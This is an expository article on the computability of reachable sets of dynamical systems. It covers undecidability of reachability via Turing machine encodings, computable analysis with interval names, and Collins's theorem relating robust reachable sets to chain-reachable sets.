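# Computability of reachable sets and robust computation by continuous dynamical systems

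## Why reachability is undecidable for systems on real numbers

A dynamical system consists of a state space and a rule for how the state changes. The state might be the position and speed of a car, or the contents of a computer's memory. In discrete time, the rule is a map f that sends each state x to the next state, f(x). Applying f repeatedly from a starting point x₀ produces a trajectory x₀, f(x₀), f(f(x₀)) and so on. In continuous time, a differential equation replaces the map and gives the velocity at every state. The reachable set contains all the states the system can visit, at any time, from a given set of initial states X₀. For a map, it is the union of X₀, f(X₀), f(f(X₀)) and all further images.

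Much of the interest in reachable sets comes from verification, the part of engineering that checks a design against its requirements, such as that trains do not collide or that a radiotherapy machine does not deliver a lethal dose. Collins (2016), in *Model checking dynamic systems*, explains that one can check such requirements by computing the reachable set. The safety question is whether the system ever reaches a given set U of unsafe states. The system is safe if U and the reachable set have no state in common.

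If the state space is finite, a computer can answer the safety question by listing states. If the states are real numbers, no algorithm answers it in general, even for very simple maps. Two theorems relate this difficulty to the effect of small disturbances. Pieter Collins proved that one can compute a reachable set from approximate data exactly when arbitrarily small disturbances add nothing to its closure (the set together with its limit points). Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Emmanuel Hainry proved that systems on a bounded space can decide only decidable questions if they withstand such disturbances.

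An arbitrarily small error at each step can make a safe system unsafe. Let f(x) = x/2 + 1/4 on the interval [0, 1], and let X₀ be the interval [0, 1/4]. The successive images of X₀ are [1/4, 3/8], [3/8, 7/16] and so on, each half as long as the last. Together with X₀, they fill the interval from 0 up to, but not including, 1/2. If the unsafe set is everything from 1/2 upwards, the system is safe, but its states get arbitrarily close to 1/2. If a fixed error ε > 0 is added at every step, the state eventually passes 1/2 and approaches 1/2 + 2ε. Simple algebra is enough to decide safety in this example, but the undecidability result concerns maps for which no such shortcut is available.

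### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

In computability theory, a question is a family of yes-or-no problems, one for each input. A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts when the answer is yes and runs forever when it is no. While the algorithm is still running, we cannot tell which answer is correct. A question is decidable when both it and its negation are semi-decidable, because we can run the two algorithms in parallel until one halts.

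The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input, is the standard example of a problem that is semi-decidable but undecidable. If the program stops, running it will eventually confirm this. But no algorithm can give the correct answer in every case. If a program H could, we could use it to write a second program D. Given the text of any program p, D would use H to find out whether p stops when run on its own text, then loop forever if p stops and stop if p does not. When run on its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it does not stop, so H cannot exist. This argument rules out a single method that works for every program, but individual cases may still be easy. As Collins points out, a loop whose condition is always true clearly never ends.

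Reachability is also semi-decidable but not decidable. Suppose a map has rational coefficients, the starting point is rational, and rational inequalities describe a set U. An algorithm can then confirm that the system reaches U by computing the trajectory exactly, step by step, and stopping when the trajectory enters U. Safety is the negation of reachability: the system never enters U. To prove that no algorithm decides reachability, one builds for each program a system that enters U exactly when the program stops.

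### Storing a tape in one number

The construction starts from a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a program running with unlimited memory. The machine has finitely many control states, a tape of cells that each hold a symbol, and a head over one cell. At each step, it looks up its control state and the symbol under the head in a finite table, which gives the next control state, the symbol to write and the direction to move the head. The tape is infinite, but a machine with a finite input has used only finitely many cells at any given moment.

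A map on real numbers has to hold all this in a few coordinates. The obvious idea is to read the tape as a binary fraction, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, give two reasons why it fails. The binary fractions 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes can coincide. Reading the first symbol also requires a jump from 0 to 1 at the point 1/2, and a continuous function cannot jump. The remedy, which they trace to work by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag in 1991, is to write the tape in base 4 and use only the digits 1 and 3. A word w₁w₂…wₙ of zeros and ones then has the code

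ν(w) = (2w₁ + 1)/4 + (2w₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2wₙ + 1)/4ⁿ.

The word 10, for instance, has the code 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125, and the empty word has the code 0. Words that begin with 0 have codes of at least 1/4 and below 1/2, and words that begin with 1 have codes of at least 3/4. Take a continuous function that equals 0 up to 1/2, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3/4, and equals 1 from there on. Its value at the code of any non-empty word is the word's first symbol.

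Changing the tape is equally simple. In *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, Bates (2026) puts a symbol a in front of a word with code v by replacing v with (v + 2a + 1)/4, and removes the first symbol a by replacing v with 4v − 2a − 1. For example, removing the 1 from the word 10 turns 0.8125 into 3.25 − 3 = 0.25, the code of the word 0.

Two such numbers encode the whole tape. Let r be the code of the word that starts under the head and runs to the right, and let l be the code of the word to the left of the head, read outwards from the head. If the instruction is "on reading a, write b and move right", then r becomes 4r − 2a − 1 and l becomes (l + 2b + 1)/4. For example, if the tape holds only the word 10 and the machine replaces the 1 by a 0 and moves right, the pair (l, r) changes from (0, 0.8125) to (0.25, 0.25). A move to the left takes a symbol from l and puts it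 in front of r. A third coordinate q records the control state, with value i/N for state i out of N.

Each line of the table is now an affine formula, which multiplies by constants and adds constants, on one region of the cube [0, 1]³. Together, these formulas define a piecewise affine map. Let U be the set of points whose third coordinate marks a halting state. Started from the code of an input, the system enters U exactly when the machine halts on that input, so an algorithm for the safety question would solve the halting problem. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, state the theorem for piecewise affine maps on a bounded set. Bournez and Campagnolo (2009) note in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* that two coordinates are enough. The question is undecidable even for a single fixed map, with only the starting point as input, if the map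 is built from a universal Turing machine, which can run any program on its tape.

The difficulty arises from the map's motion and not from the constants in its description, because every coefficient is rational. An arbitrary real constant, by contrast, can hold an infinite amount of information. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) mentions the number whose nth binary digit is 1 exactly if the nth Turing machine halts, and a system with access to that constant could solve the halting problem.

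Safety is also harder to verify than reachability, because it is not even semi-decidable. Reachability is semi-decidable, so if safety were too, both would be decidable. Blanc (2026) explains in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that, in general, an algorithm can list the pairs of points that a trajectory connects, but no algorithm can list the remaining pairs. Any algorithm for proving safety that never certifies an unsafe system must therefore fail to certify some safe ones.

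### Why the simulation needs unlimited precision

Because the encoding leaves a gap, comparing the stored number with 5/8 gives the correct first symbol as long as the error stays below 1/8. The simulation therefore doesn't need exact comparisons, but it does need exact storage, because two words that differ only in symbol n have codes just 2/4ⁿ apart. That distance is 0.5 for the first symbol, about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the tenth and about 1.8 × 10⁻¹² for the twentieth.

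An error of that size does no harm until the machine returns to symbol 20. To bring that symbol under the head, the system has to remove the nineteen symbols in front of it, and each removal multiplies the stored number and its error by 4. Nineteen removals multiply the error by about 2.7 × 10¹¹, so an initial error of 10⁻¹² grows to about 0.27. This is more than twice what the comparison with 5/8 tolerates, and the machine may read a 0 where it wrote a 1. Double-precision arithmetic keeps 53 significant binary digits and each symbol takes up two, so a word of 27 symbols that begins with 1 no longer fits.

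Adding more digits only delays the failure, because a Turing machine may use any amount of space, and Blanc (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, describes a correspondence between the space a computation uses and the precision the system needs. No algorithm can predict the required space for every program. A machine confined to a known number of cells has finitely many configurations, so it either halts or repeats one of them and loops. An algorithm that predicted the space for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

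All of this depends on the state space being bounded. In an unbounded space, one can represent configurations by whole numbers, which stay at least 1 apart however long the tape grows. Bournez and Campagnolo report a theorem of Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu that differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides can simulate Turing machines on an unbounded space despite errors up to some fixed size. But a bounded region of finite dimension has room for only finitely many points at least ε apart. If noise blurs all differences smaller than ε, a system on such a region seems to have only a finite memory, and the halting problem is decidable for machines with finite memory.

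### The conjecture that exactness is to blame

This reasoning impressed researchers working on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as a heater with a thermostat does. Asarin and Bouajjani recall that a "folklore conjecture" appeared soon after the first undecidability results for such systems. The conjecture was that undecidability comes from sensitivity to tiny changes and never occurs in real systems.

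In 1999, Martin Fränzle called the undecidability results "artifacts of an overly idealized formalization" and conjectured that reachability becomes decidable under a range of realistic assumptions about noise. In the same passage, which Bournez, Graça and Hainry quote in *Robust computations with dynamical systems*, he concedes that the first claim does not establish the second. If noise destroys the encoded tape, one particular proof of undecidability no longer applies to noisy systems, but this does not provide an algorithm for them, and another proof of undecidability might still work.

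Fränzle (1999), in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, presents a partial algorithm for proving the safety of hybrid systems with linear or polynomial dynamics. It can fail only where safety depends on the complete absence of noise, as it does for the map x/2 + 1/4 when everything from 1/2 upwards is unsafe. Fränzle considered such cases unlikely in practice. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) still attributes much of the difficulty of hybrid systems to models that leave no tolerance for error.

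Whether the conjecture is true depends on how one defines disturbance. In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) refuted a version in which a system accepts or rejects whole bundles of neighbouring trajectories. Asarin and Bouajjani, however, proved that reachability is decidable for systems whose reachability answers do not change under arbitrarily small errors in the dynamics.

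### Neural control loops

The question matters for modern neural control loops, in which a neural network repeatedly computes the input to a physical system, called the plant, from the plant's state. For example, a network N can control a car that follows another. The state x consists of the gap between the cars and their two speeds. Ten times a second, N computes an acceleration u = N(x) from the current state, and the car keeps that acceleration until the next reading. If p(x, u) denotes the state a tenth of a second later, the loop is the discrete-time system x′ = p(x, N(x)). The initial states form a box of permitted gaps and speeds, the unsafe set contains the states in which the gap has closed, and the safety question is whether the car can ever hit the one in front. No algorithm answers this question for all neural control loops, because a small network applied repeatedly to its own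 output can simulate any Turing machine, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm proved. Their simulation needs an exactly encoded tape, while a real car's sensors measure the gap and the speeds to a few digits.

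## Computing with numbers, maps and sets known only approximately

If a sensor measures the gap between two cars as 21.4 metres, with an error of at most 0.05, the controller has only the interval from 21.35 to 21.45 metres to work with. A better sensor would give a shorter interval, but never an exact number. Computable analysis studies what a computer can do with such data. Collins (2020), in *Computable analysis with applications to dynamic systems*, describes its subject as the operations whose exact result an algorithm can approximate to any known accuracy.

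### Numbers as endless lists of intervals

A name of a real number x is an infinite list of open intervals with rational endpoints. Each interval, including its endpoints, lies inside the one before it, and x is the only number that lies in all of them. One name of 1/3 begins (0.3, 0.4), (0.33, 0.34), (0.333, 0.334). Every number has many names, and any finite part of a name locates the number to some accuracy.

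A machine cannot do arithmetic on real numbers represented by their decimal digits. Collins gives the example of multiplying 0.333… by 3. However many 3s the machine has read, the next digit may be a 2, which makes the product less than 1, or a 4, which makes it greater than 1, so the machine can never write the first digit of the answer. Intervals avoid this problem because the machine can multiply the endpoints by 3 and write (0.9, 1.2), (0.99, 1.02), (0.999, 1.002) and so on.

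Alan Turing ran into the same problem. His 1936 paper defined computable numbers by their digits, and his 1937 correction replaced the digits with a description based on overlapping intervals, an idea he credited to L. E. J. Brouwer (Avigad and Brattka, 2012, *Computability and analysis*). Both definitions give the same computable numbers, and they differ only when a number is the input to a further computation.

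The machine that works on names is a Turing machine with an endless input tape, an endless output tape and work tapes. It reads the input and writes the output from left to right. It never erases an output symbol, even though it has read only a finite part of the input when it writes one. It runs forever, and Collins (2010), in *Computable Analysis with Applications to Dynamic Systems*, counts a run as valid only if the machine writes infinitely many symbols. A map f is computable if some such machine turns every name of every x into a name of f(x). The input may be a list of ever better measurements rather than the output of a program.

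Multiplication is computable in this sense. Working to three decimals, Collins multiplies the interval [3.141, 3.142] for π by [2.718, 2.719] for e and rounds the result outwards to [8.537, 8.544]. Shorter input intervals and more decimals give a shorter result interval, so the machine reads more of the input until the result is as precise as required. Addition, the sine and the function max(0, x) are also computable. A neural network that combines weighted sums with max(0, x) is therefore a computable map if its weights are computable.

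### Maps as lists of pairs of boxes

A map can also be an input. In several dimensions, boxes take the place of intervals, and a name of a continuous map f is an endless list of all pairs (I, J) of open boxes with rational corners such that f sends the closure of I into J. For example, if f(x) = x/2 + 1/4 and I = (0, 0.5), then f sends the closure [0, 0.5] to [0.25, 0.5]. The pair with J = (0.2, 0.6) is therefore on the list, but the pair with J = (0.25, 0.5) is not, because this J does not contain 0.25 or 0.5. Every pair on the list would still be correct if I were slightly larger or J slightly smaller.

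To evaluate f at x, a machine alternates between reading the name of f and the name of x. If the list for f contains a pair (I, J) and some box in the name of x lies inside I, then f(x) must lie in J, and the machine can write J. Since f is continuous, the list contains pairs with arbitrarily small J. Conversely, Collins states in *Computable Types for Dynamic Systems* that a machine that can evaluate a map at every point can also compute a name of it.

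A finite part of such a list is compatible with many different maps. This suits an engineer who knows a brake's friction only to within a few per cent, and so can give some pairs of boxes for the car's motion but not an exact formula.

### Why every computable map is continuous

Let f be a computable map, x a point and ε > 0 a tolerance. Given a name I₁, I₂, … of x, the machine for f writes, after finitely many steps, an interval J that contains f(x) and is shorter than ε. By then it has read only finitely many intervals, say I₁, …, Iₘ.

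Any other point y in Iₘ also has a name that begins with I₁, …, Iₘ, because we can continue the list with shorter and shorter intervals around y. On that name the machine goes through the same steps and writes the same J, so f(y) also lies in J. Therefore f(y) is within ε of f(x) for every y in Iₘ, which is what continuity at x means. Avigad and Brattka report that Émile Borel stated a version of this result around 1912, more than twenty years before Turing machines.

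The theorem is mainly used to prove that something is not computable, since finding a jump is enough. For example, the step function that equals 0 for t < 0 and 1 for t ≥ 0 is not computable. Given a name of 0, a machine can never write an interval that contains 1 and excludes 0, because the input may still turn out to be slightly negative. Collins points out that the computation fails only at t = 0. He adds that step functions usually occur on the right-hand side of a differential equation, where only their integrals matter, so a description that is good enough for computing integrals avoids the problem.

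A continuous map need not be computable. For example, a constant map is continuous, but if its value is the number whose binary digits record which programs halt, no machine can compute that value to arbitrary precision.

### What a machine can confirm

To confirm that x > 0, a machine reads the name of x until it finds an interval whose left end is at least 0. If x is positive, such an interval eventually appears. No machine can confirm that x = 0. If it output this answer after reading the intervals up to Iₘ, it would incorrectly output the same answer for every other number in Iₘ.

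No algorithm can decide whether a number is zero, even when given a program that generates the number. For a program p, let xₚ be 2⁻ⁿ if p halts after exactly n steps, and 0 if p never halts. Running p for k steps determines xₚ to within 2⁻ᵏ, so a machine given any p can write a name of xₚ. A test for xₚ = 0 would therefore solve the halting problem. Avigad and Brattka credit H. Gordon Rice with the first proof that equality of computable numbers is undecidable, a fact Borel had already observed informally.

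Using a different kind of name does not remove the obstacle either. Suppose that every name began with a mark showing whether the number is zero. A machine could then test whether x = 0, but to subtract y from x it would have to write the correct mark for x − y, and so decide whether x = y. Collins cites a theorem of Andrej Bauer that, up to translation by a machine, only one kind of name makes arithmetic computable, lets a machine confirm x < y, and lets it take limits of sequences that converge at a known rate.

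The argument about x = 0 extends to every property of points. Suppose a machine halts exactly on the names of points that have a certain property. If it halts on a name of x after reading the boxes up to Iₘ, it also halts for every other point of Iₘ. Each point with the property therefore has a box of such points around it, and a set like this is called open. Conversely, if a machine can list boxes that together fill an open set U, it can confirm that x is in U by waiting until a box in the name of x lies inside a box on the list. *Computably discrete represented spaces* (2025) takes this as its definition, calling a set computably open if the map that returns "yes" on its members, and returns nothing elsewhere, is computable.

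*On the topological aspects of the theory of represented spaces* (2012) proves that a machine can compute the union of a sequence of open sets and the preimage f⁻¹(U) of an open set U, which is the set of all x for which f(x) lies in U. To test whether a point is in the union, the machine runs the tests for all the sets in parallel and stops when one succeeds. To test whether x is in the preimage, it computes f(x) and tests whether the result is in U. An infinite intersection of open sets need not be open. For example, the intervals (−1, 1), (−1/2, 1/2), (−1/3, 1/3) and so on are all open, but their intersection contains only 0 and is not open.

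A question is decidable from approximations only if the inputs with answer "yes" and the inputs with answer "no" both form open sets. The real line can't be split into two non-empty open parts, so a yes-or-no question about an arbitrary real number is decidable from its name only if the answer is the same for all numbers. A machine can avoid borderline cases only if we accept overlapping answers. For example, it can always establish either x > 0 or x < 0.001 by running both tests until one stops. For x = 0.0005 both answers are correct, and which one comes first depends on the name.

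### Sets from below and from above

Safety concerns sets of states, and a set can be partially described in two ways. A set is lower-computable if a machine can list the open rational boxes that meet it. A compact set, which in Euclidean space is a bounded set that contains all its limit points, is upper-computable if a machine can list the finite collections of open rational boxes that cover it. *Continuity and computability of reachable sets* (Collins, 2004) uses the two lists together as the full description, or name, of a compact set.

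The disc of radius 1 around the origin is computable in both senses. An open box meets the disc exactly if the point of its closure nearest to the origin is at a distance below 1. The box with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between −0.1 and 0.1 goes on the list because this distance is 0.9, while the box with both coordinates between 0.8 and 0.9 is left off because its distance is about 1.13. A machine can confirm that a collection of boxes covers the disc by cutting the surrounding square into small closed squares and checking that each one that meets the disc lies inside one of the boxes. Every cover passes this check once the squares are small enough.

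For a single point x, the two halves give the same information. A box meets the set {x} exactly when it contains x, and a collection of boxes covers {x} exactly when one of them contains x, so any name of x provides both lists.

For larger sets, the two lists have different uses. Let C be a compact set of states that a system can visit. With the lower list, the machine can confirm that C meets an open set U of unsafe states by waiting for a box that meets C and lies inside U. With the upper list, it can confirm that C avoids a closed set of unsafe states by waiting for a cover of C whose boxes contain only safe states. If C touches the unsafe set without entering its interior, neither list gives an answer. For example, the disc and the unsafe region x ≥ 1 share only the point (1, 0). No box inside x > 1 meets the disc, but every cover of the disc by open boxes contains points with x > 1.

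Some sets have only one computable half. Let s be the number whose nth binary digit is 1 exactly if the nth program halts. Let sₖ be the number whose nth binary digit is 1 exactly if n ≤ k and the nth program halts within k steps. A machine can compute every sₖ, and these numbers increase towards s. According to Avigad and Brattka, Ernst Specker constructed the first such sequence in 1949.

The interval [0, s] is lower-computable, because an open interval (a, b) with a ≥ 0 meets it exactly when some sₖ exceeds a. If it were also upper-computable, its covers would give upper bounds arbitrarily close to s, and we could tell when sₖ was within 2⁻ⁿ of s. Any of the first n programs still running at that point would never halt, since halting would add at least 2⁻ⁿ to the sum. This would solve the halting problem, so [0, s] is not upper-computable. By the same reasoning, the interval [s, 1] is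 upper-computable but not lower-computable.

When both halves are available, a machine can draw the set. Collins lays a grid over the space and runs two tests on each closed cell. The first uses the upper list to confirm that the cell misses C. The second uses the lower list to confirm that C meets an open box extending one cell further on every side. At least one of these is true for each cell, so one of the tests always stops. The cells for which the second test stops first contain all of C, and every point in them is within two cell widths of C. The machine never has to decide whether C just touches the edge of a cell, which it could not do.

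### Finitely many steps

Let f be a continuous map and K a compact set of initial states, both given by names. Collins proves that a machine can compute a name of the image f(K) from these. For the lower half of this name, the machine uses the fact that f(K) meets a box J exactly if K meets the preimage of J. The boxes I that are paired with J in the name of f together make up this preimage. The machine therefore puts J on the lower list of f(K) as soon as it finds such a pair with I on the lower list of K.

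For the upper half, boxes J₁, …, Jᵣ cover f(K) if and only if K lies in the preimage of their union. The machine searches for a finite cover of K by boxes I, each paired with one of the J's. Since K is compact, such a cover exists whenever the inclusion holds.

Applying this k times gives names of f(K), f(f(K)) and so on up to the kth image. Their union with K is the set reached by step k. A box meets the union if it meets one of these sets, and boxes cover the union if they cover each of them. For every k, the set reached by step k is therefore computable from both sides. If a controller takes ten readings a second, and the car's motion and the controller's network are continuous, a machine can compute the set of states at all readings in the first minute by taking k = 600.

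For example, under the map x/2 + 1/4 with initial states [0, 1/4], the states reached by step k fill the interval from 0 to 1/2 − 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾. A machine can confirm that the system stays below 1/2 through step 10, but only with a cover that extends less than 0.00025 beyond the reached set. The required accuracy grows with k, and can grow faster when the map stretches distances, as the maps that simulate Turing machines do. But for any fixed k, a finite accuracy is enough.

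If the number of steps is unlimited, the lower half of the argument still works, because a box that meets the infinite union meets one of its members. The upper half fails, because a single finite cover would have to contain infinitely many images, and a machine can check only finitely many.

### Approximate data and exact data

These limits apply when we have only approximations, and an exact description may permit more. For example, the equation x² − 2x + c = 0 has a real solution exactly if c ≤ 1. If c is given as a fraction, a computer can decide this by comparing c with 1. If c is given as a list of shrinking intervals, the computer can confirm that c < 1 or c > 1, but it runs forever when c = 1. Collins makes the same reservation about his own negative results. If a system is given by polynomials with rational coefficients, it may be possible to determine its reachable set exactly,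 even where approximations do not suffice.

Exact methods cover a limited range of systems. Blanc and Bournez recall that an algorithm can decide every statement of real arithmetic, which deals with polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. If the sine function is added, no algorithm can decide even all the statements that only assert that a solution exists. A symbolic program may recognise that sin(3π) = 0, but in 2016 Collins described it as an open problem whether one can always test if a number built from fractions and elementary functions is zero.

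Collins notes that no algorithm can decide from the name of a map whether the map is a polynomial with rational coefficients, since any finite part of the name also fits maps that are not. If a program used exact algebra for polynomials and approximation for everything else, the user would therefore have to specify which kind of input it was given.

Exact data can also make a map easier to evaluate. A piecewise affine map with rational coefficients may jump at the border between two regions, and the continuity theorem then rules out evaluating it from names. A computer can still evaluate it at any given rational point. Reachability for such maps is still undecidable.

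## When the reachable set can be computed: Collins's theorem

A machine can compute the set of states that a system reaches within any fixed number of steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, an arbitrarily small change in the map can cause a large change in the reachable set. In *Continuity and computability of reachable sets*, Collins demonstrates this with the family of maps

f(x) = ε + x + x² − 9x⁴,

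where ε is a small number that may be known only approximately. Let the system start at −1/4. Each step changes the state by ε + x²(1 − 9x²), so the sign of ε matters most near x = 0, where the other term almost vanishes.

If ε = 0, the map fixes −1/3, 0 and 1/3 and moves every other point between −1/3 and 1/3 to the right. The first three steps take the state from −0.25 to about −0.223, −0.195 and −0.170. The state never passes 0, because the map is increasing on this range and fixes 0. The steps get shorter as the state approaches 0, and for large n the state after n steps is roughly −1/n.

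If ε is slightly negative, the map has a fixed point a little below 0, at about −√(−ε), and the state converges to it. For ε = −0.0001, this point is close to −0.01.

If ε is slightly positive, there is no fixed point near 0. Every step that starts between −1/3 and 1/3 moves the state to the right by at least ε, so the state eventually passes 0 and then 1/3. Near 0 the motion resembles the differential equation dx/dt = ε + x², whose solution √ε·tan(√ε·t) goes from −∞ to ∞ in time π/√ε. The state therefore takes about 314 steps to get from −1/4 to near 1/3 when ε = 0.0001, and about 3,142 when ε = 0.000001. It then settles at a fixed point just above 1/3.

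The reachable set thus jumps at ε = 0. It contains no positive number when ε ≤ 0, but extends beyond 1/3 for every small positive ε. Suppose all states from 0.1 upwards are unsafe. The system with ε = 0 is safe, and its states stay at least 0.1 from the unsafe set. But if we know only that ε is within 10⁻⁹ of 0, we cannot tell whether the system is safe, because with ε = 10⁻⁹ the state passes 0.1 after about 99,000 steps. Collins points out that the difficulty disappears if we know ε exactly.

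### Chains with small errors

Collins describes the effects of small disturbances using a concept from Charles Conley's work. An ε-chain of a map f is a finite sequence of states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which each xᵢ₊₁ is less than ε away from f(xᵢ). From here on, ε is the size of the permitted error, and f₀ is the map x + x² − 9x⁴. A state x is chain-reachable from X₀ if, for every ε > 0, some ε-chain leads from a state in X₀ to x. The chain may differ for each ε and usually gets longer as ε shrinks. The chain-reachable set is the intersection, over all ε > 0, of the sets R(ε), where R(ε) is the set of all states at which ε-chains from X₀ end. Blanc remarks that researchers have rediscovered this idea several times under different names.

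The chain-reachable set contains every reachable state, since a trajectory is an ε-chain without errors. If X₀ is compact, the chain-reachable set also contains the limit points of the reachable set. For every ε > 0, some trajectory ends within ε of such a limit point x, and replacing the trajectory's last state with x gives an ε-chain. The same argument with ε/2 shows that the chain-reachable set is closed.

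For f₀ started at −1/4, the closure of the reachable set consists of the trajectory and its limit 0. The chain-reachable set also contains every z between 0 and 1/3. Applying the inverse of f₀ repeatedly to z gives points that decrease towards 0, so for any ε > 0, one of these points, w, is smaller than ε. An ε-chain can follow the trajectory from −1/4 until it is within ε of 0, step to 0, step to w, and then follow f₀ without errors to z. The point 1/3 is a limit of such states, so it is chain-reachable too.

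The chain-reachable set is exactly the trajectory together with the whole interval [0, 1/3]. At −0.1, for example, f₀ moves the state to the right by 0.0091, so a chain with smaller errors cannot return to the left of −0.1 once it has passed that point. It takes only a few steps to get there, and small errors cannot move it far from the trajectory in so few steps. Beyond 1/3, f₀ moves states to the left and again outweighs small errors.

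For the map x/2 + 1/4 with initial states [0, 1/4], by contrast, arbitrarily small errors add nothing to the closure of the reachable set. The ε-chains reach exactly the states in [0, 1/2 + 2ε). The intersection of these sets over all ε > 0 is [0, 1/2], which is also the closure of the reachable set.

### The three parts of the theorem

Let f be a continuous map and X₀ a compact set of initial states, both given by names. Collins proves the following:

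- The closure of the reachable set is always lower-computable.
- The chain-reachable set is upper-computable if it is compact.
- If the chain-reachable set is compact, the closure of the reachable set is computable from both sides exactly when it equals the chain-reachable set.

Collins calls the reachable set robust if it satisfies the condition in the last part. The theorem also covers multivalued maps, which send a state x to a set F(x) of possible next states. Such maps can describe a car whose driver may choose any acceleration between two limits, or a system with an unpredictable disturbance.

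The first part is easy to prove, because a machine can compute the set of states after n steps for every n, and an open box meets the closure of the reachable set exactly when it meets one of these sets.

### Continuity from one side

The argument that computable maps are continuous also applies to sets, and gives a one-sided form of continuity for each of the two lists. If a machine puts a box J on the lower list after reading a finite part of the names of f and X₀, then J must meet the reachable set of every system whose names begin with the same part. A lower-computable set therefore cannot suddenly lose a region when the system changes very slightly and, by the same argument, an upper-computable set cannot suddenly gain one.

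The reachable set of the quartic map suddenly gains a region when the map's parameter rises above 0, so a machine that works from names cannot compute the set's upper list when the parameter is 0. The set never suddenly loses a region, which agrees with the first part of the theorem.

By contrast, the chain-reachable set is not lower-computable in general, which Collins proves with the quartic map. For each slightly negative value of the parameter, the initial state is the map's fixed point just below 0. This point attracts nearby states, so small errors stay small and the chain-reachable set is the fixed point alone. When the parameter is 0, the fixed point is 0 and the chain-reachable set is [0, 1/3]. An arbitrarily small decrease in the parameter from 0 therefore shrinks the set from an interval to a single point, which rules out lower-computability.

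*Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification* (2026) uses the same one-sided condition for maps that send closed sets to closed sets and preserve inclusion. Such a map is robust at a set C if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that enlarging C by δ on all sides enlarges the result by at most ε. The condition always holds if the input space is discrete, which is one way to explain why the problem does not arise for programs that work on whole numbers.

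### Computing the chain-reachable set from above

The proof of the second part uses trapping sets, which here are bounded open sets U that contain X₀ and for which f maps the closure of U into U. Collins shows that if the chain-reachable set K is compact, then K is the intersection of all trapping sets.

Every trapping set U contains K. The image of the closure of U is compact and lies inside the open set U, so for some ε > 0 all points within ε of the image also lie in U. An ε-chain that starts in X₀ therefore stays in U, so every chain-reachable state lies in U.

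Conversely, every open set V around K contains a trapping set. We may assume V is bounded. Since f maps K into itself, there is a smaller open set W around K whose closure lies in V and is mapped into V by f. If ε is small enough, the first state outside W of any ε-chain that leaves W lies in the shell between W and the edge of V. Suppose that for every ε > 0 some ε-chain from X₀ reached the shell. The shell, including its edges, is compact, so these states would accumulate at some point of it as ε shrinks. That point would be chain-reachable and so belong to K, but K lies inside W and has no point in the shell.

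Therefore, R(ε) lies in W for some ε > 0. If we enlarge R(ε) by a small enough distance η on all sides, f maps the closure of the enlarged set to points within ε of f(R(ε)). These points all belong to R(ε), because an ε-chain can reach them with one more step. So the enlarged set is a trapping set, and for small η it lies in V.

A machine can search for trapping sets made of boxes. For each finite cover of X₀ by open boxes, it tries to confirm from the name of f that f maps the closure of every box into the union of the boxes. Whenever it succeeds, the boxes cover K, and so does any larger collection. Every trapping set contains one made of finitely many boxes, so the search eventually produces every cover of K.

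For f₀ started at −1/4, the interval (−0.26, 0.34) is a trapping set, because f₀ is increasing there and sends its endpoints to about −0.234 and 0.335. An interval around −1/4 whose right endpoint b is between 0 and 1/3 is not a trapping set, because f₀(b) is at least b. If the parameter is −0.0001 instead of 0, the interval (−0.26, 0) becomes a trapping set, because the map sends 0 to −0.0001.

Collins applies this result to safety in *On the Computability of Reachable and Invariant Sets*. The reachable set is a subset of K, so a machine can confirm that a system is safe whenever K lies inside an open set of safe states.

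### Systems that the machine cannot yet tell apart

If the closure of the reachable set equals K, the third part of the theorem follows from the other two. One machine produces the lower list of the reachable set and the upper list of K, and together these lists form a name of K. The machine doesn't require the equality to be verified beforehand.

For the converse, suppose a state z is chain-reachable but is not in the closure of the reachable set. Suppose also that a machine could compute the upper list of this closure for every system. For f, it would eventually write a cover that leaves out z. By then it would have read only finitely many pairs (I₁, J₁), …, (Iₖ, Jₖ) from the name of f. The image of the closure of each Iᵢ is compact and lies in the open box Jᵢ, so there is a δ > 0 such that, for all k pairs, every point within δ of the image of Iᵢ lies in Jᵢ.

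Replace f by a slightly enlarged system F, which may send x to any point within δ/2 of f(x). The pairs read so far are also correct for F, so F has a name that begins with them. Given this name, the machine writes the same cover. But z is chain-reachable for f, so some chain with errors below δ/2 leads from X₀ to z. This chain is a trajectory of F, so the reachable set of F contains z and the cover is wrong for F. A machine that never writes a wrong cover can therefore never exclude z.

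Although F is multivalued, the argument also works for single-valued maps, which describe the many real systems with only one possible next state. We take a chain from X₀ to z with errors below δ/2 and remove any loops, so that all its states are different. We then change f slightly in a tiny neighbourhood of each state xᵢ before the last, so that the new map sends xᵢ exactly to xᵢ₊₁. The new map is continuous, fits every pair read so far, and reaches z. We don't need this construction for the quartic map, since a sufficiently small positive parameter has the same effect.

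The argument relies on the machine receiving only the name of f and having to be correct for every system. A program written only for f₀ could hard-code the fact that the parameter is exactly 0.

Including the disturbance in the model does not remove the problem either. Suppose we allow an error of up to 0.01 in every step of the quartic map and ask for all states that are reachable with such errors. In the worst case, the error adds 0.01 at every step, which is equivalent to raising the parameter by 0.01. The reachable set then jumps when the parameter is −0.01 instead of 0. Collins notes that when the possible next states fill out a region, as they do here, a machine can approximate the reachable set from inside, by boxes that consist entirely of reachable states. But the chain-reachable set remains the best upper approximation.

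### When the chain-reachable set is unbounded

The second part of the theorem requires the chain-reachable set to be compact. Collins shows why with a multivalued map F on the real line. If the current state x is at most 0, the next state must be 0. If x is positive, the next state can be either 0 or x.

This system never leaves 0 if it starts there. With errors smaller than ε, however, it can reach every positive number, because it otherwise stays where it is and the error can add almost ε at each step. This holds for every ε > 0. No negative number can be reached for every ε, because the next state is never below 0 before the error and so stays above −ε after it. The chain-reachable set is therefore [0, ∞), although the reachable set contains only 0.

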